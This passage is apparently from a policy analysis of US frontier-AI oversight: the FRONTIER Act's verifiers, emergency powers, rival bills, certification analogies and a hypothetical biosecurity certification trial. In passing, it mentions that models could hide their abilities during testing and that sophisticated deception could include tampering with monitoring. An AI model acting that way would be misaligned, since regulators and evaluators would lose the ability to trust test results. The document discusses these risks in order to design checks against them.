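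Outside an emergency, the bill gives no one direct power to make a company carry out the verifier's recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules would have to address when corrective action is mandatory, which might fill part of the gap. But that instruction appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, and a company could dispute how far it reaches. Without such a rule, a company could tell its verifier on day 14 that it disagreed about the alarm and keep selling the model.

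The emergency power in Section 8 is much stronger. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgment, without advance notice if the danger was too urgent to allow it. That order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

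The bill defines "imminent" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the secretary could argue that a serious risk exists today even if no disaster is about to happen. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

The company could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. If both sides used all their time, five days would be left to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. At the hearing the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, whereas under certification the burden of proof would be on the company.

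The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Companies would get a published order, stated reasons and a way to challenge the restriction in court, and officials would have somewhat less discretion than they do now.

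### Who would want a strict verifier?

The main weakness in the design is that the company would choose the verifier and, presumably, pay it. A verifier that depends on a company's fees may start to see the risks as the company does, or soften a finding to keep the contract. Regulators call this capture, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned about it in a September 2026 paper.

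The danger is greater if only a handful of companies need a verifier, because losing one customer could cost a verifier a large part of its income. The bill guarantees access for whichever verifier a company has retained, but it sets no minimum contract length and does not limit the company's freedom to replace a strict verifier when the contract ends.

The bill has more specific conflict-of-interest rules for ordinary auditors than for verifiers, although verifiers have the more sensitive task. A company could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The bill leaves the rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. A strict Under Secretary could write better rules than Congress would, including waiting periods and limits on other business. Accenture might then struggle to get a license because of its commercial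 partnership with Anthropic. A more lenient Under Secretary could accept much closer ties.

The threat of losing a license does push the other way. A verifier that approved a dangerous model to please one client could lose all its clients, so its own interests would favor some strictness. But the threat has three problems:

- **It may come too late.** The Under Secretary would often learn that a verifier had been too lenient only after an incident, or after another verifier repeated the work.
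- **It rewards defensive reports.** A verifier keeps its license if it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. It could protect itself by listing every conceivable problem, which would make the serious ones harder to find.
- **The government may hesitate to use it.** If only two or three firms have licenses, revoking one could leave several developers without a verifier.

A careless verifier would have little to lose besides its license. The bill sets fines for developers but none for verifiers, and it protects verifiers from lawsuits over disasters caused by the models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since a small firm could not insure itself against a disaster costing billions.

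An independent verifier still needs good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events. The bill requires developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. It doesn't specify which logs developers must create, so a verifier with a right to see records may find that the ones it needs were never made.

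Employees can sometimes supply information missing from the records. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the bill omits whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. Anyone could confidentially report an incident to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not protect an employee fired for doing so. A separate bill, Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would help, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported that no committee had marked it up.

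In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the government, rather than private verifiers, has to start by doing the checking because no independent private market for it exists yet. ARI's more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would have government examiners do most of the checking at first and supervise private verifiers. In the final phase, the government would assign one verifier to each type of risk.

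If the government assigned verifiers to companies, the verifiers would lose much of their incentive to please the companies. Congress could add this to the FRONTIER Act and still use private verifiers. Companies could pay into a common fund, and the Under Secretary could choose the verifier and decide when to replace it. ARI's first phase would be harder, because the government would need many more technical staff than CAISI or the EU's AI Office has been able to hire easily.

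### The case for the bill

Supporters see the bill as much better than earlier proposals in Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. She praised its strong auditing rules and its narrower limits on state laws, but wanted changes. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, called it imperfect but thought Congress could pass it.

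Private verifiers also have practical advantages. They can offer higher salaries than a government agency and adopt new tests without waiting for a new regulation. Unlike the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA, they would not be employed by the applicant, and they would report directly to the government.

The sponsors' other main argument is that companies need one national standard, so that developers know which rules apply and verifiers can learn one set of requirements instead of several. The strength of this argument depends on what happens to state laws, which is now the main dispute over the bill.

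### State laws

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

These laws require less than a licensed verifier would. Only Illinois will require yearly audits, and Tam describes them as compliance audits, so those audits are closer to the FRONTIER Act's ordinary audit than to its verifier's judgment of whether the safeguards are adequate.

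The bill does not delay its limits on state laws, but it would give large developers a year before they needed a federal safety framework or auditor. States could therefore lose the power to enforce some of their rules before the federal replacements took effect.

Other California bills have proposed different roles for private assessors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act gives that protection to the verifier instead, which is better for people harmed by a model because they could still sue its developer. The 2025 version of AB 1405, a more modest bill, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct.

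California may soon go further. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations would put every major AI company under continuing oversight by independent evaluators and let the state order an emergency shutdown. They would also allow limits on the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI. The legislature was due to return on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to follow through. The FRONTIER Act as introduced could block the oversight by independent evaluators.

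### Rival federal bills

On November 19, three House members published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, announced in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The discussion draft's test for blocking a model is unacceptable danger, which appears to be broader than the FRONTIER Act's test of imminent catastrophic risk and therefore closer to certification. Senator Mark Warner also uses the name SAFE AI Act for a proposal in which NIST would lead the testing of AI models.

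The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on November 10, would give the government the direct access that the FRONTIER Act leaves out. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that before releasing a model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency the model and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

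Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a good argument for having the government test whether a model can help build a weapon. But an agency with 30 days per model would learn less about how a company runs its safety program than a verifier who stayed for years, so the two bills could work together.

Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. It covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so it would be better suited to such a case.

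Anthropic's draft bill would make the government ask a judge before stopping a model, while the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act first and defend the order afterward. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the company's draft much weaker. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for more. His November 30 outline included independent testing, evaluators with "employee-like access" and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

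### Prospects in the new Congress

Congress now looks unlikely to pass H.R. 9925 before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, in which case the bill would expire and have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, but the parties still disagree about state laws. Wiblin, who wants California to act, reported hearing in Washington that there was essentially no prospect of overriding state AI laws before January.

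Democrats will then control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats would still need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so they would need 31 more representatives and 11 more senators.

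Trahan is already rewriting the bill for that Congress. The version she summarized on November 19 would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules and override only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast noted a week later that she had not published the text and that it was unclear whether Obernolte would still support the rewritten bill. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, opposes barring states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones and is writing his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

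The provision for licensed verifiers could well survive these changes, since the dispute is mostly over whether states can set their own rules. But the sponsors promised companies a single national standard, and a bill that lets California add stricter rules would lose much of its appeal to those companies. Democrats may find it easier to strengthen the bill than to keep enough Republican support for it.

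## What certifying a frontier model would require

Makers of aircraft, reactors and cars give regulators evidence because they can't sell their products without the regulators' approval. Nobody who tests frontier models in the United States, Britain or the EU can withhold such approval yet.

| | Who may see engineering data | Who may test | Who chooses the evaluator | Who controls publication | If the maker refuses access |
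|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners (FAA) | The FAA, and company staff acting for it | The maker, then the FAA | The FAA, which can delegate to a unit inside the maker | The FAA, except for trade secrets | No certificate |
| US weapons | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, from Defense Department files | The armed services, with the Director overseeing them | Congress, which gave the Director the job by law | The Director, who reports to Congress | Full production has to wait for the tests |
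| US reactors (NRC) | NRC staff, who can also read the applicant's working files | The applicant; the NRC can run its own calculations | The NRC, with a standing committee of outside experts | The NRC, except for confidential details | No approval |
| US diesel cars (EPA and California) | The agencies, through compulsory disclosures | The maker, the agencies and anyone who rents a car | The agencies, or whoever rents the car | Whoever ran the test | No certificate for the next model year |
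| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by request or order | The Commission or its experts, if it has legal grounds | The Commission | The Commission, which doesn't have to publish | Fines, and possible limits on the model |
| CAISI and UK AISI | The two institutes, as far as the developer agrees | The two institutes, as far as the developer agrees | The developer decides whether to let them in | Unclear, because the full agreements are not public | No penalty under the agreements |
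| Evaluators invited by companies | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The company | The evaluator, after the company's redactions | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A licensed verifier | The verifier | The company, from among the license holders | The company, though officials can contest redactions | A court order and fines of up to $1 million a day |

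The biggest difference is the consequence of refusing to provide evidence. If an aircraft maker withholds a calculation from the FAA, the aircraft stays off the market because the evidence is incomplete. An AI developer that withholds a training log from the Commission risks a fine, and one that withholds it from CAISI risks only losing CAISI's goodwill. In both cases, the model stays on sale unless an official acts to stop it.

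Depth of access matters less than it first appears. Formally, the Commission can examine a model about as thoroughly as the NRC examines a reactor design. But the NRC begins its review when a company applies, while the Commission needs legal grounds to begin and will usually do so after the model is released.

The AI arrangements also split up powers that a single engineering regulator holds. Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training, but the company picks them. The Commission picks its own experts, but they don't work inside the company between investigations. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would choose the verifier, and the commerce secretary could stop a model but would have no right to test it.

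### The conditions for a certificate

To certify a model, a regulator would need a definite safety claim with a pass mark, the developer's data, the right to run tests, evaluators the developer doesn't choose, the power to refuse or withdraw approval, and rules for retesting. Neither the EU nor the United States has all of these.

Certification needs a definite claim, which specifies the model, its safeguards, the people who might misuse it and the harm in question. It also needs a pass mark, which sets how much risk is too much. Volkswagen's diesels had to stay under 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer, but no government has published a comparable number for a frontier model. California's law covers safety frameworks, but each developer writes its own and so largely sets its own pass mark. According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI has no universally accepted auditing criteria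 that are detailed enough to use. They want auditors to commit to their questions, measurements and criteria before seeing any results.

The European Commission has the strongest rights to data now in force, and US federal officials have nothing comparable. A right to request data isn't enough by itself, as the FAA found with Boeing's MCAS, so the developer should also have to report bad results without being asked and update its file when the model changes. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

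The Commission can also order tests. CAISI and UK AISI test only by agreement, though they sometimes get early access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described giving both institutes access at several stages of a model's development. A certifier would need a right to that early access, enough computing power, and a version of the model without refusal training. It would also have to confirm that customers get the model it tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this with a statistical signature, a pattern in a model's behavior that would reveal a substitute.

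The EU's arrangement is the only one now running that lets a regulator appoint outside evaluators over a developer's objection. Anthropic has proposed that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Payment arrangements are harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues hoped for progress by the end of 2026 toward ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company being audited, but Anthropic still plans to pay Accenture directly.

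After the Commerce Department acted against two Anthropic models in June, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States was able and willing to intervene but had no clear answer on who should decide or what evidence should be enough. A certification law would have to settle those questions before a dispute began, which would also help companies by showing them what they had to prove.

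### How access limits confidence

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much a reader can rely on the conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover a company's practices as well as its models, so they differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Differences between the documents and what staff do; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
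| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; white-box access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

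An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also report that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. An auditor would need AAL-3 to rule out a large secret training run.

Volkswagen could well have passed an audit at AAL-2. Auditors at that level assume the company isn't actively deceiving them, and anyone who repeated Volkswagen's laboratory tests would have got the same good results. A certificate based on AAL-2 would therefore need heavy penalties for lying and strong protection for whistleblowers, to make up for what the auditors can't see.

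The January 2026 paper describes AAL-1 as achievable and projects that AAL-2 will be ready by the middle of the year. It gives early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but only if significant investment begins soon. OpenAI's November pilots include some of what AAL-2 requires, such as access to training data and some researchers, but each pilot covers a narrow question. A regulator starting work in 2027 should probably plan on AAL-2 and state the level on the certificate, so that nobody mistakes the certificate for a guarantee against fraud.

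Even accurate test results can mislead a certifier who examines too little of the company. A developer might submit its best-behaved model while its own staff use a riskier one. It might also secure its public service but leave the weights on a poorly guarded training server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without its filters.

### Retesting after a change

A developer can make an AI product more dangerous without retraining the model, for example by letting it use a new tool, loosening a filter, or sending some customers' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of those conditions changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded pending review.

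Experts don't yet agree on what counts as a material change. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to define the term, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

A workable rule might require full retesting when a developer trains a model further in a dangerous field, gives it a new way to act in the world, or weakens a safeguard that the certificate relied on. For smaller changes, the regulator could rerun a fixed set of automated tests overnight. It would also need to reopen a certificate when someone discovers a new jailbreak, even if the developer has changed nothing.

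The regulator should compare each update with the last version it tested in full, and not only with the previous update. Suppose a rise of 5 percentage points in a model's success at a dangerous task triggers a retest, and each of ten updates adds 2 points. No single update reaches the trigger, but together they add:

10 × 2 = 20 percentage points

The rule for changed aircraft had a similar weakness in the case of the 737 MAX.

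### Anthropic's aviation-style proposal

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies each backed a different form of regulation. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarized their proposals, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The new body would start with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum, led by the United States and modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify companies and countries.

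In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that frontier models, like airplanes, should have to pass technical testing and audits, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fail. He had earlier favored transparency laws because he thought detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably miss the real dangers. By June 2026 he believed the dangers were clear enough to regulate.

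The Advanced AI Framework from Anthropic (2026) sets out the detailed plan. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A lab that spends that much but has no revenue would therefore be covered, although it would not face the FRONTIER Act's stricter duties. Each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. The evaluator would examine the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

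A government agency could act on any of these grounds:

- The developer had not completed and published its risk reports or the independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The ground covering time and access is a strength because a company that gave its evaluator less than a week would risk its next release, whereas now it risks only criticism. Evaluators could also publish almost anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the developer had treated them.

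But the framework is much weaker than aircraft certification. It doesn't clearly require the evaluator to finish before a model goes on sale, and the agency would have to identify a violation to stop a model. One of its optional safeguards would also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under that option, the agency couldn't block a model even if its own scientists found a danger that the developer and evaluator had both missed. The NRC's confirmatory analysis would lose much of its value under such a rule.

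Anthropic offers these safeguards because it worries about arbitrary or politically motivated decisions, which is reasonable given the Commerce Department's action against its models the same month. But courts and equal-treatment rules could address favoritism without stopping the agency from using its own evidence.

Axios described Amodei as wanting the power to block releases "from Day 1". Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says policymakers could begin with a "lighter-touch approach". The framework lists going to court as one of several options, and Anthropic's draft bill uses that option.

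In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) criticizes OpenAI's rival blueprint on grounds that also apply to much of Anthropic's plan. Both plans would regulate loss of control and AI systems' progress in improving themselves, but Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure either. Khan does see a sharp difference over enforcement, since OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but give it no power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

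Industry critics object to measures much milder than certification. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported resistance to the audits and data sharing in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that follow existing industry practice had become law. An aviation-style law would therefore probably face strong opposition, even though one leading developer is asking for something like it.

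### Protecting weights and trade secrets

Developers worry that an evaluator could steal the weights or misuse their access in other ways. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities alone can help someone work out a model's size and architecture. A dishonest evaluator could also use a version without refusal training to plan a cyberattack.

An on-site reading room is usually enough for documents. The evaluator reads them on a company computer, using a temporary account that opens only the files needed for the job. The FRONTIER Act would let companies insist on this for their yearly auditors and restrict copying and note-taking, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. A complete ban on notes would be a mistake in certification, because a second expert must be able to check how the first reached a conclusion. The notes could stay in a locked archive at the company,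 with the regulator holding the key.

Controlled interfaces, which let evaluators study or fine-tune a model without copying its weights, work better for testing. But a developer that runs the interface may be able to see the test questions or interfere with the answers.

A secure enclave could solve both problems. It is a protected part of a computer chip that hides code and data even from the machine's operator, so the developer can't read the questions and the evaluator can't take the weights. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues reported in January, however, that the trials had used only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still required everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such tools needed to become more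 efficient before anyone could rely on them for very large computations.

For now, a certifier would have to combine reading rooms and controlled interfaces with its own inspection of the developer's servers. This leaves some risk of leaks and cheating. Banks and drug companies accept similar risks when they open their files to inspectors, although a stolen model could do more harm than a stolen drug formula.

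### Delay, missing standards and scarce staff

Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models in the first 22 days of September 2026. If each had needed an AAL-2 audit lasting several months, customers would have waited far longer than they are used to. Security teams would also have waited longer for better tools to find flaws in their own software, so the delay would have harmed safety as well as business.

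The workload depends heavily on which releases need a full review. Suppose six companies each release a model every two months, and a full review takes 90 days. The number of reviews under way at any time would average:

36 models a year × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 9

With ten specialists on each review, the regulator would need about 90. If only two releases a year from each company were different enough to need a full review, it would have about three reviews under way at a time and need about 30 specialists. For the other releases, it could concentrate on what had changed, much as the NRC did with NuScale's second design.

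Starting before training ends would also save time, because the regulator could settle the claim, the pass mark and the test methods months before release. But approval shouldn't be automatic when a deadline passes. Khan says of OpenAI's plan that such a rule is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with every release.

The lack of agreed standards is a more serious objection. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", and that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Bad standards could also do harm if companies trained their models to pass a poor test and customers trusted the certificate.

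A regulator could start by certifying narrower claims. Testers already have usable, if imperfect, ways to measure how much a model helps with cyberattacks and biology, so an early certificate could cover those and explicitly exclude loss of control. The FAA's special conditions for novel features serve a similar purpose. The public might still read "certified" as "safe", and the regulator would have to work hard to prevent that.

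Skilled people are probably scarcer than money. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which Anthropic's framework starts to apply, but the EU's AI Office has struggled to find people with the right skills. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists from several organizations. Former employees of AI companies could take on narrow technical tasks without leading the audit, which would use their knowledge while limiting their influence over the result.

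### Hypothetical: a claim about biological weapons

This case and all its numbers are imaginary. A developer applies to sell a model called H and claims that it gives novices no material help with a biological weapon.

The regulator first defines the terms of the claim so that it can be tested. A novice is an adult with no laboratory training. "No material help" means that H, with its normal safeguards, raises a novice's chance of completing a set of stand-in tasks by less than 5 percentage points compared with internet search alone. Government biosecurity specialists choose the stand-in tasks, which are harmless but require some of the same skills, and keep the details secret.

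The comparison is with people who have no AI. If the regulator instead compared H with the best model already on sale, each new model could add a little help and still pass. The FRONTIER Act has a version of this problem. For weapons, it counts only assistance "not otherwise publicly available", so a careless release by one company could lower the standard for all the others.

The regulator asks for:

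- the exact model and filters that customers will get, and a version without refusal training;
- records of what the developer removed from the training data, with a way to search the rest for dangerous material and leaked test questions;
- every internal biology test, including abandoned ones, with full transcripts;
- records of how often the filters failed, and of attempts to misuse earlier models, with customers' names removed;
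- the results of attempts to break into the servers that hold the weights;
- interviews with the staff who ran the tests and built the safeguards.

The main test is a randomized trial with 1,200 novices in three equal groups. One group has only internet search, the second has search and H as customers would get it, and the third has search and the version of H without refusal training. Graders don't know which group each participant was in. Meanwhile, experts try to get past H's filters, and other testers fine-tune the model to see whether it has abilities it didn't show in earlier tests.

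The regulator assigns the evaluators, and the developer pays into a common fund. A university team runs the trial, an AI evaluation group tests the model, a security firm checks the servers, and government specialists handle anything secret. None of them may have worked for the developer in the past year. A statistician outside these teams repeats the analysis.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits its full file. |
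| 10 | The regulator accepts the file or rejects it as incomplete. It fixes the pass mark and the method of analysis. |
| 11–30 | Evaluators read the records, interview staff and run automated tests. |
| 31–75 | The university team runs the trial while experts attack the safeguards. |
| 76–90 | The evaluators and the outside statistician analyze the results separately. |
| 91–100 | The developer can correct factual errors but can't change the conclusions. |
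| 105 | The regulator decides and publishes its reasons, leaving out dangerous details. |

This schedule is tight for work with human volunteers and would be realistic only if the university team had recruited them before the application arrived. A later update that left the model's biology skills and filters unchanged might need only a few days of automated checks.

The regulator would refuse the certificate if the developer withheld important records, if the model under test differed from the one for sale, or if experts found a repeatable way past the filters and the developer couldn't block it. It would also refuse if it had good reason to think that H was hiding its abilities and the testers couldn't determine whether it was, or if the trial couldn't rule out a rise of 5 points or more.

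Suppose 40 of the 400 people with search alone complete the tasks (10%), compared with 48 of the 400 with the normal version of H (12%). The estimated rise is only 2 points, but the 95% range around it is:

2 ± 1.96 × √(10 × 90 ÷ 400 + 12 × 88 ÷ 400) ≈ 2 ± 4.3 percentage points

The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 6.3. The regulator refuses the certificate because the developer has not shown that the rise is below 5. If the law instead required the government to prove that H was dangerous, the model could go on sale with the same trial results, because the range includes zero.

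Suppose also that 120 of the 400 people (30%) using the version without refusal training succeed. H clearly contains dangerous knowledge, and the developer's claim depends almost entirely on its filters and on preventing theft of the weights. Any certificate would have to make both safeguards conditions of approval, and the regulator would need to check them more often than anything else in the file.

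The developer could fix any weaknesses the experts had found and pay for a larger trial. With 900 people in each group and the same success rates, the top of the range would fall to about 4.9 points, and H would meet that part of the test.
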